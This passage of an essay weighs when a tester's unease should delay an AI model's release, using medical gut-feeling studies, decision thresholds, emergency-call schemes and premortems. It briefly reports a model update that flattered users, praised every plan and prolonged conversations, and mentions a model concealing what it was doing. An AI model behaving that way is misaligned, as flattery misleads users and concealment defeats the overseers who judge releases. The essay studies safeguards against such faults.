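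The most important difference for deciding whether to listen to a hunch is how much the other evidence already covers. The English researchers recorded dozens of symptoms and signs, and the feeling added little to them. But *Integrating Clinical Signs at Presentation and Clinician's Non-analytical Reasoning in Prediction Models* (Urbane, Petrosina and colleagues, 2022), a second Riga study, suggests that feelings can improve predictions. It compared a formula built from six clinical signs with one built from four signs, the doctor's gut feeling and the doctor's sense of reassurance, and tested both at six other hospitals. Given one child with a serious bacterial infection and one without, the formula that included the feelings gave the infected child the higher risk 75% of the time, compared with 69% for the formula based only on signs.

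Most of that improvement may have come from doctors' feeling that an illness was mild. In a simplified score based on the second formula, that feeling subtracted three points, while a gut feeling that something was wrong added one. The comparison is also less reliable because the doctors had not answered the question about gut feeling in time for 161 of the 517 children at the first hospital. Still, the result agrees with the earlier evidence that people's impressions can be useful inputs to a formula.

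Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a simple rule that largely rules out serious infection in a child if the doctor has no gut feeling that something is wrong and the child has no breathlessness, no temperature above 39.5°C and, between the ages of one and two and a half, no diarrhoea. The rule caught 97% of serious infections and correctly ruled out serious infection in 87% of the children without one. In the Belgian study, doctors' gut feeling alone caught only 62% of the infections.

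Familiarity with the patient may matter as well. A family doctor often knows how a child normally behaves, but most of the Riga doctors had never met the children they saw. The evidence on professional experience is mixed. In Riga, the likelihood ratio was 4.9 for qualified paediatricians and 2.4 for trainees, but the confidence intervals overlapped. At the Mayo Clinic, reviewers confirmed 79% of the deteriorations flagged by nurses with more than a year's experience and 68% of those flagged by newer nurses. In a Dutch study from the cancer review, 43% of patients referred on a gut feeling by doctors with more than 15 years' experience had cancer, compared with 26% of those referred by less experienced doctors. The Belgian study found no advantage for experienced doctors. A company therefore has some reason to discount a complete beginner's unease, but little reason to rank its testers by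 seniority.

### From patients to AI models

Like the Belgian doctors, the testers of OpenAI's HH had a feeling that conflicted with a reassuring formal assessment. The cues were also similar, since the parents had noticed a change from earlier illnesses and the testers had noticed a change in tone.

The English study suggests that a tester's unease about a fault will probably add less if the company already measures that fault well than if no test covers it, as with HH's sycophancy.

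The likelihood ratios can't be applied directly to AI testing. They ranged from about 2 to 25 among doctors doing fairly similar work, and AI testing differs from that work far more than the doctors' jobs differed from each other. Doctors also look for known diseases and can often learn within days whether a patient had one, unlike testers trying to foresee a new kind of catastrophe. Even so, Van den Bruel told the University of Oxford that doctors now have less experience of serious childhood infections because vaccination has made these infections rare.

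Each child in these studies was also a separate case with its own outcome. A single AI release may have dozens of testers, but they all judge the same model and may influence one another, so their warnings are not dozens of independent cases. The release may then affect millions of people at once.

The largest gap is that neither OpenAI's post-mortem nor Anthropic's staff surveys provide the four counts needed for a table like the Belgian one. A company could start collecting them by asking every tester before each release whether something felt wrong, and later having people who had not seen the answers judge whether the model caused harm.

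That would take a long time using releases alone. If one update in ten were harmful, a company would need about 60 updates to collect six harmful ones, the number the Belgian likelihood ratio is based on. At the pace of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, that would take roughly 12 years. A company could learn faster by also having testers record their feelings about unreleased candidates, and thoroughly examining all those candidates, including the ones that aroused no unease. This would measure how well testers sense faults that a thorough examination can find, but not how well they sense harms that appear only after release.

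## How strong a warning must be to justify delay

To decide whether to delay a release, a company needs to know the base rate of harm and roughly how bad each kind of mistake would be, as well as the likelihood ratio. Doctors have the same problem when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a method for calculating how probable a disease must be before treatment is the better choice. They thought it could also help doctors analyse the effect of "soft" clinical data, a description that also fits a tester's unease.

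### The threshold formula

Suppose a delay costs *C* if the model is harmless and brings a net benefit *B* if the model is harmful, where *B* is the harm avoided minus the cost of the delay. Let *p* be the probability that the model is harmful. Delay is the better choice on average when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *B*)

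*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical version as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy patient. The two formulas are identical if *H* is the harm from a needless delay.

Suppose a delay does 1 unit of damage and releasing a harmful model does 21, so *C* = 1 and *B* = 20. The threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. To find *p*, the company first converts the base rate to odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. With a base rate of 1%, the odds of harm before any warning are 1 to 99.

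| Warning | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 1% | Release |
| **One weak warning** | 2.8 | 2.8% | Release |
| **Two independent weak warnings** | 7.8 | 7.3% | Delay |
| **One strong warning** | 25 | 20% | Delay |

The ratios of 25 and 2.8 come from the Belgian and Spanish studies of doctors' gut feelings, and nobody knows whether AI testers come close to either. In this example, delay is justified if the ratio is above about 5. Even after the strong warning, with its ratio of 25, four out of five delays would be needless, but delaying would still be justified because the fifth would prevent more damage than all five delays cause.

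The formula assumes that a delay always prevents the harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for imperfect treatments by dividing the harm of treatment by only the part of the disease's damage that the treatment prevents. For a release, the threshold becomes the cost of delay divided by the product of the harm and the chance that staff find and fix the fault in time. If that chance is one half, the threshold doubles to 9.5%. If it is one in five, the threshold is 24%, and even the strong warning is not enough. A company therefore has less reason to delay if it has no idea what to look for than if its testers can point to a suspicious conversation.

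Companies can also investigate before deciding. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added this possibility and derived two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and orders a test between them.

Suppose a quick check of the model costs 0.1, catches 80% of harmful models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. With the same costs as before, the check is the best choice when the probability of harm is between about 1.2% and 16%. One weak warning, which puts the probability at 2.8%, justifies the check but not a delay. The strong warning justifies delaying without waiting for the check's result, because the check would miss 20% of harmful models.

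### Testers who share an office and a model

In the table, two weak warnings justified a delay only because they were independent. Independence means that among harmless models, one tester's unease doesn't make another's more likely, and the same is true among harmful models. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that repeating a weak test for a rare disease eventually gives an accurate diagnosis, but only if the results are independent in this sense.

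Testers who work together will rarely meet this condition. They compare the new model with the same predecessor, may try similar prompts, and talk to each other. If the model has a harmless but irritating habit, such as ending every answer with a question, it will probably bother several of them. Asking the testers separately keeps them from copying one another, but they can still react to the same habit.

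Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources gives only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. A common formula for the effective number of sources is

effective number = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of sources and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine AI models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates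 Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten AI judges, which made them worth about 3.5.

These judges were AI systems, so their correlations may not apply to people, but a similar correlation would reverse the decision in the earlier example. The Spanish doctors felt alarm about 59% of the patients with serious disease and 21% of the others. Suppose two testers judge models as accurately as the doctors judged patients, and their answers have a correlation of 0.39 both among harmful models and among harmless ones. Both testers would feel uneasy about 44% of harmful models and 11% of harmless ones. Their joint likelihood ratio would be about 4 instead of 7.8, and the probability of harm would be 3.9%, which is below the threshold.

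The company must also count the testers who are not uneasy. If only two of three equally able, independent testers are uneasy, the probability is again only about 4%. A report that "two testers are worried" omits information that could change the decision if it doesn't say how many were asked.

### When the inputs are unknown

So far the base rate and the likelihood ratio have been exact numbers. More realistic ranges might be 0.1% to 5% for the base rate and 2 to 10 for the likelihood ratio. The probability of harm after a warning would then be between 0.2% and 34%. Since the threshold of 4.8% is inside this range, the company can no longer use the formula to decide whether to delay.

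Picking a number in the middle doesn't help much, because the result depends on the kind of average. The arithmetic mean of 0.2% and 34% is about 17%, which would justify a delay, but the geometric mean is about 3%, which would not. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can defend. He recommends reporting the whole range and using a decision rule that does not require a single probability.

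Several such rules exist, and they can be applied to the same costs as before.

| | The model is harmless | The model is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | 0 | −21 |
| **Delay** | −1 | −1 |

### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of release is −21 and the worst outcome of delay is −1, so the company delays. Because maximin ignores probabilities, the company would delay whether or not the testers felt uneasy. It would never release anything that could conceivably be harmful.

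A milder version compares the worst *expected* outcomes across the range of probabilities. After a warning, the probability of harm could be as high as 34%, so the worst expected outcome of release is about −7 and the company delays. If the testers' silence halved the odds of harm, the highest probability would be 2.6% and the worst expected outcome of release would be about −0.5, so the company would go ahead. Warnings can therefore change the decision under this version, but *Knightian uncertainty* rejects it, arguing that an ordinary Bayesian would behave this way only with very strange prior beliefs.

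Minimax regret compares each option with the best choice the company could have made if it had known the truth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes an action's maximum regret as its greatest distance from the optimum. Releasing a harmful model has a regret of 20, because the loss is 21 and a delay would have reduced it to 1. Delaying a harmless model has a regret of 1. The company chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret, so it again delays.

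The answer changes if the company can release the model to only some of its users. Manski shows that minimax regret then favours dividing people between the two options, which limits how large either mistake can be. If the company releases to a fraction *f*, its regret is 20*f* if the model is harmful and 1 − *f* if it is harmless. These are equal when *f* = 1/21, so the company would release to 4.8% of users. The earlier threshold was the same number, but it was a probability of harm rather than a share of users.

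Dividing users like this makes sense only if the damage grows in proportion to the number of users. That is roughly plausible for flattery, but much less so for help with biological weapons, where one malicious user could cause most of the damage.

Manski also acknowledges that decision theory deals with possibilities the decision maker can list. If a tester cannot name the problem, the company can list only "something is wrong" and guess how bad it might be. The 21 in the table is such a guess, and both maximin and minimax regret depend on it.

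### A committee of probabilities

The theory of imprecise probabilities represents a person's belief as a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares this set to a committee. If every member thinks the same option is better, whether delay or release, the company should choose it.

In the example, members who think harm is unlikely favour release, while those who assign it a higher probability favour delay. The vote for delay would be unanimous only if the warning had a likelihood ratio above 50, which is what it would take to persuade the member who started at 0.1%. A unanimous vote for release would require evidence that slightly lowers the odds of harm, because the member who started at 5% already favours delay.

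In *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) compares several rules for a divided committee. One of them, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. Release and delay both pass, so the company may do either. The philosopher Jon Williamson considers this paralysing. One reply, given in the encyclopedia, is that the theory is supposed to represent cases where the evidence does not settle which option is better. That is a fair defence of the theory as a description of belief, but a manager still has to choose between release and delay.

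Imprecise beliefs create a further problem when decisions come in sequence. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A person with imprecise beliefs may refuse each bet, although taking both guarantees a profit of 5. Elga originally argued that no rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both. He later acknowledged in a correction that other philosophers had found such a rule, but it has odd consequences in other cases.

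An AI company could make a similar mistake. On Monday it delays a release, and on Friday it releases the model anyway, having learned nothing new. Each decision is permissible on its own. But the company has lost four days and taken the same risk, so it is worse off than if it had released on Monday, whether or not the model is harmful. It can avoid this by choosing a plan for the whole week instead of making two separate decisions.

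The company also can't plead total ignorance, because it has to rule out some probabilities before it can learn from its testers. If its set includes every probability from 0 to 100%, ordinary evidence leaves the set exactly as wide as before, a problem known as belief inertia. Someone who says that nobody can know anything about the risk therefore has no basis for treating a tester's warning as informative.

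### When delay can also be disastrous

These examples have assumed that the harm from delay is small and certain. But a rival with weaker safeguards might overtake the company during the delay and cause a disaster. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued more generally that precaution can count against every option, including doing nothing.

Suppose that if the model is harmless, there is a 5% chance that delay causes a loss of 30 instead of 1. The average loss from a needless delay rises to 2.45, and the threshold for delaying rises to about 11%. One strong warning, at 20%, still justifies a delay, but two independent weak ones, at 7.3%, no longer do. The possible disaster means the company needs stronger evidence before it delays, but evidence can still change its decision.

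The other rules change more abruptly:

- Under maximin, the worst outcome of delay is now −30, compared with −21 for release, so the company releases. It would do so even if the chance of the rival's disaster were one in a billion.
- Under minimax regret, the greatest regret is 30 for delay and 20 for release, so the company again releases. If it can divide its users, it now gives the model to 60% of them instead of 4.8%.
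- With imprecise probabilities, suppose the chance of the costly delay is anywhere from zero to 5%. The warning now needs a likelihood ratio of about 122 to make the vote for delay unanimous, so the committee is even more likely to be divided.

If the company had guessed a loss of 15 instead of 30 from the rival's disaster, both maximin and minimax regret would again favour delay. People often propose these rules because they distrust guesses about probability, but when both options could end in disaster, they depend on equally doubtful guesses about which disaster would be worse. Minimax regret still seems more useful, because it at least accounts for what the company gives up by being cautious.

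The harm from a delay also depends on which dangers continue during it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the danger of using an existing model, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how much its abilities increase. A pause in development stops only the second kind. If the company does not use the pause to make its models safer, it faces the same training danger when it resumes, in addition to the danger from running the old model for longer.

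Gan tries to quantify this using judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which thinks that if the leading developer stood still, its closest rival could catch up in roughly 12 months. In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, so the developer has at most 30 months before the rival catches up. Safety research has to cut the final model's danger by a factor of 57 to keep it below a fixed monthly limit. This would take about 17 months if all of the developer's computing power went to safety research. But if that research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the developer cannot both stay below the limit and finish within 30 months.

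Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in this sense, so the exact figures are very uncertain. The model still shows that the value of a pause depends largely on what researchers can accomplish during it. A tester's unease is a better reason for a one-week delay if someone has a plan for using that week.

### The value of keeping the choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a closely related problem in environmental planning. They considered whether to develop a piece of land now or preserve it for the time being. Development was irreversible, but someone who preserved the land could still develop it later, after learning more about its value.

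Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the calculation. Without new information, the planner has to choose the option with the best expected result. With new information, the planner learns the truth first and then chooses the best option in each case. Option value is the difference:

option value = expected value of the best choice after learning − value of the best choice before learning

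Suppose a model is worth 10 if it is harmless and −21 if it is harmful, and the probability of harm is 10%. Releasing it now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 21, or 6.9 on average. If the company could learn the truth first, it would release only a harmless model, which raises the average to 0.9 × 10, or 9. The option value is the difference, 2.1, so a delay that loses 1 is worthwhile. The option value would equal that loss if the probability of harm were about 4.8%, which is the earlier threshold.

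Fisher stresses that postponing a decision is valuable only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. A company gains nothing by waiting a month if it doesn't investigate, or if it has already promised to release the model whatever it finds. The OECD adds that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. If the company would permanently lose its lead by waiting a month, releasing now also preserves an option, and the company has to compare that option with the one preserved by waiting.

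The threshold therefore depends heavily on how easily a company can reverse its decision. The costs in this table are invented. Each threshold is the cost of a pause divided by the harm the pause would prevent.

| Decision | Can the company undo it? | Harm if it goes wrong | Cost of a pause | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Release a hosted model** | Mostly, by restoring the old version | 3 | 1 | 33% |
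| **Release open weights** | No | 60 | 1 | 1.7% |
| **Continue a training run** | Partly, by returning to a saved copy | 10 | 0.2 | 2% |

A hosted model runs on the company's own computers, so the company can replace it. OpenAI rolled back HH within days, which limited the damage. With the figures in the table, even the strong warning would not justify delaying such a release, and the company would do better to go ahead and watch the model closely. This works only if the harm is quickly visible, because a rollback could not undo an impulsive decision that HH had already encouraged. The apparent problem with GG went unnoticed for longer, and a rollback is worth much less if a fault would take months to discover.

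Open weights are the numerical values that make up a model, published so that anyone can download and run it. The developer cannot recall the copies and may be unable to stop people from removing the safeguards. One weak warning, which raises the probability of harm to 2.8%, is enough to justify delaying an open-weight release.

Stopping a training run is usually easier to reverse than continuing it. Engineers can save the model's current state, examine it and resume later, though this leaves computers idle and delays the work. An engineer's vague unease can therefore justify a short pause even if the probability of a serious problem is low. If the suspected danger is what the model might do inside the company, waiting until the release decision could be too late.

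Sometimes a company can learn what it needs to know only by letting people use the model. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which comes from expanding a technology, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. They assume that expansion is irreversible. A regulator who does not know what a firm has learned, or how much it cares about harm to others, then gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the firm can expand in each period and adjusting the cap as new evidence arrives.

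*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar point about companies that adopt AI. A pilot costs less than full deployment, and the company learns something about its own use of the technology while keeping the larger decision open. Waiting also keeps that decision open, but without this experience. A limited release could do the same for a developer if it includes the kinds of users and conversations in which the suspected fault would appear.

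### Cluster thinking and the Bayesian reply

Every calculation so far relies on a single model of the decision, so one bad number can determine the result. If the benefit of 20 is replaced with 20 million because the AI model might cause a global catastrophe, the threshold falls to one in 20 million, and almost any unease would stop a release. Putting an enormous value on curing diseases with AI has the opposite effect, so that almost nothing would stop a release.

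Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discusses this problem in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014). Sequence thinking means making a best guess about each part of a problem, combining the guesses in one model and accepting the result. Cluster thinking means looking at the problem from several perspectives and limiting how much any uncertain one can affect the decision, however high the stakes it implies.

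Karnofsky mainly argues that a single mistake can ruin a long chain of reasoning. He cites a ten-step argument for having one's body frozen after death, with each step estimated to be 50–80% likely. If the true probability of one step is 1 in 100,000, or if the argument omits an unlikely but necessary condition, the conclusion is completely wrong. He adds that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and do not let one extreme result dominate. He also compares someone taking drastic action on a speculative argument to someone who knows they are drunk. Both should be wary of doing anything unusual, because they would be checking their reasoning with the same unreliable judgement.

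For HH, cluster thinking would mean giving the testers' unease some weight alongside the offline evaluations, the A/B tests and the record of earlier updates. The unease alone would not block the release, but even a very favourable A/B result could not cancel it out. The perspectives also have to be different. The A/B tests and the thumbs-up signal both measured what users liked, so together they provided less than two independent reasons for releasing the model.

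Karnofsky also thinks that the more unusual a proposed action is, the stronger the case for it must be. This is harder to apply to a release, because it depends on what counts as normal. At a company that releases a new version every few months, the testers would have to justify a delay, whereas those who wanted to launch would have to make the case if the company normally waited until everyone was satisfied. Karnofsky admits that favouring what is normal can lead people to conform to seriously mistaken views. He also credits sequence thinking with being easier to explain and criticise and with producing more original ideas, and he believes the world needs more of it. He prefers cluster thinking mainly for the final choice between options.

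A Bayesian can reply that none of this requires a special rule. Unease is ordinary evidence with a likelihood ratio, even if nobody knows the ratio precisely. The Bayesian can assign some probability to harms nobody has thought of, and can value waiting more when new information might change the decision. Bayes' rule also reduces the influence of unreliable estimates, as in the earlier example where a test score of 2.0 shrank to 1.0. Karnofsky partly agrees, since he regards both styles of reasoning as approximations to an ideal one, and has argued that formally combining several models also tends to limit the weight of very uncertain ones.

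The remaining disagreement is mostly practical. The Bayesian answer is correct if the company's probabilities properly reflect how little it knows, but people who invent numbers under pressure may not produce such probabilities. A fixed limit on each argument protects against some of their mistakes, but it also applies when a speculative argument for an enormous danger is right.

A company that does not trust its own estimates can still use the formula to work backwards from a decision to the assumption behind it. Suppose managers accept a base rate of 1% and the original costs of 1 and 20, but want to release a model despite a tester's unease. They are then acting as if the tester is less than five times as likely to feel uneasy about a harmful model as about a harmless one. At a base rate of 0.1%, the lowest they consider plausible, the threshold rises to 50 times. The managers may have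 good reasons to believe the ratio is below the threshold, such as a long record of false alarms from the same tester, and colleagues can ask to see that record before the release.

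## Procedures that let unease slow or stop a decision

Managers can check a tester's record of false alarms only if someone wrote the alarms down at the time. The company also needs to decide in advance how to respond when a tester says that a model feels off. If its only options are to ignore the tester or cancel the launch, it will usually ignore the tester, because a weak warning rarely justifies cancelling. A graded response lets the company match its action to the strength of the warning, using increasingly expensive steps such as a second opinion, a short delay, a limited release and a halt.

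### From a note to a halt

The table sets out one possible version for a company that releases a model every few months. The costs are rough guesses.

| Step | Who decides | Cost | When the concern lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Record the concern** | The tester, without asking permission | Minutes | When the tester withdraws it, though the note stays on file |
| **Get a second look** | A safety lead outside the launch team | A day of a colleague's time | When the colleague finds nothing odd and the tester has no further examples |
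| **Try to articulate it** | The tester and an interviewer | A few hours | When the cause turns out to be harmless, such as a new way of formatting answers |
| **Design a test** | The evaluation team, after agreeing with the tester what result would count | Several days | When a sufficiently sensitive test finds nothing |
| **Delay or limit the release** | A named release officer | A week or more of lost use | On a date fixed beforehand, unless new evidence has appeared |
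| **Halt** | The chief executive, with advice from people outside the launch team | Possibly months | When staff have fixed the fault, or the chief executive has signed a written reason for accepting the risk |

Testers should record their impressions before they see any scores or talk to each other. A tester who knows the A/B tests went well may dismiss a doubt, and one who knows the launch went badly may remember a doubt they never had. Testers who feel no unease should record that too, because the company can't calculate a likelihood ratio without those reports.

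The colleague who takes the second look should use the model for an hour or two before hearing what the doubt is. Someone who has been told the model flatters people will look for flattery and probably find some.

Developers also need a way to drop a concern, or any doubt could block a decision indefinitely. The stronger the warning, the more reassurance they need before dropping it. In the earlier example, the company could run a quick check before deciding, and delay was the better choice if the probability of harm was above 4.8%. If the check finds nothing, the probability after the weak warning falls from 2.8% to about 0.6%, which is lower than before anyone felt uneasy, so the company can reasonably drop the concern. After the strong warning, the same result lowers the probability from 20% to 5.3%, which is still just above the threshold, so the company would need more reassurance.

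A delay should have an end date and a plan for using the time. Without an end date, the launch team has to keep arguing for release. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before wide internal use was a short pause with a fixed end.

Staff do not have to take the steps in order. The neonatal nurses watched a baby more closely after one early sign but called a doctor immediately after a late one. Similarly, a tester who has seen a model conceal what it was doing should be able to ask for a delay at once. A company about to publish open weights also has reason to start at a higher step in the table than one updating a chatbot it can roll back.

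### Turning a feeling into a test

Cognitive task analysis, the interview method that drew out the nurses' hidden cues, is one way to take the third step. Kahneman and Klein explain that researchers cannot expect people to say accurately why they made a decision. The interviewer therefore asks a tester about a particular incident, rather than why the model feels off, and infers the cue from the answers.

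In a common form of this interview, the critical decision method, the interviewer and tester go over the same incident several times. The tester first picks a conversation that felt wrong and describes it without interruption. The interviewer then puts the events in order and looks for the moment when the feeling began. On the next pass, the interviewer asks what the tester noticed at that moment, what they had expected, and how the previous version would have replied. Finally, the interviewer changes the details, asking whether the answer would still have felt wrong if it had been half as long, or if the user had asked about a recipe instead of their medication. An hour of this with OpenAI's testers might have turned a complaint about "tone" into "it praises every plan I show it", and a colleague could then count how often that happens.

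The interview can also produce a neat but false explanation, because a tester under friendly questioning will want to supply one. The company should treat the answer as a hypothesis and check it on fresh conversations. For instance, the tester could read 20 unlabeled pairs of replies, each with one from the old version and one from the new, and pick the reply that feels wrong. Someone guessing would pick the new version 15 or more times only about 2% of the time. A tester who does so is responding to a real difference in the text, although it could be harmless. The evaluation team would then have to measure the suspected fault itself, perhaps by counting how often each version praises a plainly bad idea.

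A tester who can't point to a single bad reply may still be right. One complaint about HH was that it tried to prolong conversations, which nobody could notice from single replies.

Gary Klein's premortem starts from an imagined failure and works back to its causes. Before a launch, the person running the meeting tells the team to imagine that the model was released and that six months later the release has ended in disaster. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why, and then they read out their reasons in turn. Because the exercise assumes a failure, an uneasy tester can describe one without claiming that it is likely or seeming disloyal to colleagues who want to launch. If the tester's reason is "It told people to stop taking their medication," somebody can write fifty test conversations about it.

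The evidence for premortems is fairly thin. In a 2010 experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan by more than ordinary criticism did. That is an improvement only if they had been overconfident. People can always invent a disaster, so a company that held premortems only for launches someone already disliked would collect reasons against only those launches. A company would do better to hold one before every launch, along with a second that assumes the company delayed and regretted it.

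### Emergency teams that nurses can call

Many hospitals let ward staff call a team of intensive-care specialists before a patient's heart stops. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports the largest early trial of this idea, known as MERIT. The investigators randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce such a team, while the other 11 carried on as before. Nurses could call the team if a patient's breathing, pulse, blood pressure or consciousness crossed a set limit, or if they were seriously worried about a patient who met none of these criteria.

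The hospitals with the new teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 at the others. Their combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000, compared with 5.86 at the others. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time, so the trial can't establish that the teams reduced the rate. If they did, the hospitals made about ten extra calls for each event they prevented, which might well be worth it.

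Critics and supporters have offered several explanations. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell across the two groups combined during the trial, which left fewer events in which to detect a difference. The hospitals had four months to train staff and six months of measurement, and a habit of deferring to senior doctors may take longer to change. Staff also made limited use of their new right to call the team, calling it for only 30% of the patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care. The trial may also have hidden some benefit by counting transfers to intensive care as failures, because an early call can properly end in one.

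Other evidence looks better for the teams but is weaker. *A prospective before-and-after trial of a medical emergency team* (2003) reports that one hospital had 63 cardiac arrests in the four months before it introduced a team and 22 in four months afterwards, with about 21,000 patients in each period. Such a comparison can mislead, because MERIT found a general decline that included hospitals without a new team. A later analysis of MERIT's data, *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, found fewer adverse events where a larger share of calls came early. But it defined an early call as one not associated with a cardiac arrest or death, so a hospital with fewer arrests would have a larger share of early calls even if calling early achieved nothing.

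According to *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls*, none of the hospitals assigned to use a medical emergency team in the MERIT trial had since stopped using one. Staff evidently valued the teams, which counts in the teams' favor, but people also keep procedures that only reassure them.

MERIT did not test worry separately from the numerical limits, so it provides little evidence about how useful nurses' worry was. It provides more evidence about whether staff use their permission to call for help. They often failed to call even when a patient had crossed a written limit and nobody could have accused them of acting on a hunch. An AI company that announces that any tester may ask for a delay should expect testers to ask less often than they feel uneasy.

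### Martha's Rule

England has extended a similar right to patients and their families. Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after her family had repeatedly raised concerns about her condition. Under Martha's Rule, patients, relatives and staff can ask a different team for an urgent review, without having to name a disease, if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding.

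NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026. Families and carers made 72% of them. Reviewers judged that 4,336 calls, or 32%, concerned a patient who was acutely deteriorating. Of these, 574 led to a transfer to intensive care, a specialist or another higher level of care, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment, such as scans, oxygen or antibiotics. Together, these two groups made up 19% of all calls.

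Calls have kept rising, passing 19,000 in total by July 2026, with a record 1,678 that month, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). The monthly figure is still small compared with the roughly 1.5 million hospital admissions in England each month. A six-month pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts produced 69 calls and needed no additional clinical staff. So far, the right to call has not overwhelmed hospitals as some feared, at least nationally.

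Callers were often worried, with good reason, about patients whose early warning scores looked acceptable. Hospital staff use this score, which combines signs such as heart rate and temperature, to decide when a patient needs urgent attention. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deteriorating patients. In 1,816 of these cases (81%), the score was too low to trigger a review, yet 1,248 of those 1,816 calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment.

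These figures don't provide a likelihood ratio, because nobody counted the patients whose families were worried but did not call, or who deteriorated without anyone being worried. The reviewers also knew someone had raised the alarm, which may have made them more likely to order a scan. NHS England released the data as management information and advises caution. A three-year research programme that began in July 2026 may give a clearer answer.

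One detail of the scheme would be easy to copy. Staff are supposed to ask each patient at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. They had asked this in 1,854 of the recent cases of deterioration, and the answer was the reason for the call in 448. Of those calls, 80% led to a transfer or a change in treatment. A company that asks every tester a fixed question before each release may likewise hear doubts that nobody would have volunteered.

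Staff made only 14% of the calls, but 60% of their calls concerned acute deterioration, compared with 29% of calls from families. The remaining calls were often about real problems, such as delayed medication or poor communication. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous nurse writes that her hospital's earlier version of the service received five to ten calls a month for years, mostly from people genuinely worried about a patient's condition. Wider publicity has since brought more calls about complaints and waiting times. She wants hospitals to offer suitable routes for those problems and keep this one for deterioration. An AI company will need the same separation if testers start to use a safety procedure for complaints unrelated to safety, such as objections to a model's humor.

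### A cord that anyone can pull

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord that turns on a signal and summons a team leader while the line keeps moving. If the two of them fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station, they cancel the signal and the line keeps moving. Otherwise, that section of the line stops until they have finished.

A worker can reasonably pull the cord on a slight suspicion because most pulls cause little disruption. The threshold formula shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a second look at an AI model costs a hundredth as much as a delay and finds half of all serious faults. The second look is then worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above about 0.1%, compared with 4.8% for the delay. This uses the earlier costs and ignores the second look's own false alarms.

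People also learn more from frequent stops than from rare ones. Each time a worker pulls the cord, they usually find out within minutes whether something was wrong, and the team leader learns whose doubts tend to be right. Someone who can object only by stopping a major launch may do it once in a career, under great pressure. Pulling the cord is part of the job, but colleagues will treat an objection that stops a launch as an accusation.

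The comparison is limited because a car worker usually has a written standard for the task and can point to the loose part. The cord is therefore better evidence for making it easy to stop work than for trusting vague doubts. Car lines also produce nearly the same thing every minute. The nearest equivalent in AI development is probably a training run, which an engineer can pause to look into an odd curve. A public launch has no convenient stopping point unless the company creates one, for instance by giving the model to a few thousand users first.

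### OpenAI's promise to block launches

After withdrawing the HH update, OpenAI promised to block launches on qualitative signals even when the A/B tests look good. It also said that someone would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and that faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch. In some cases, it planned to add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it before release. If testers were uneasy, the company could then choose a limited release instead of launching or cancelling.

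The promise about qualitative signals leaves out most of what the table above is meant to settle, including how many testers have to object, who weighs their objection against the metrics, and what would resolve it. A manager could listen to an uneasy tester, decide the signal was too weak, and launch without breaking the promise.

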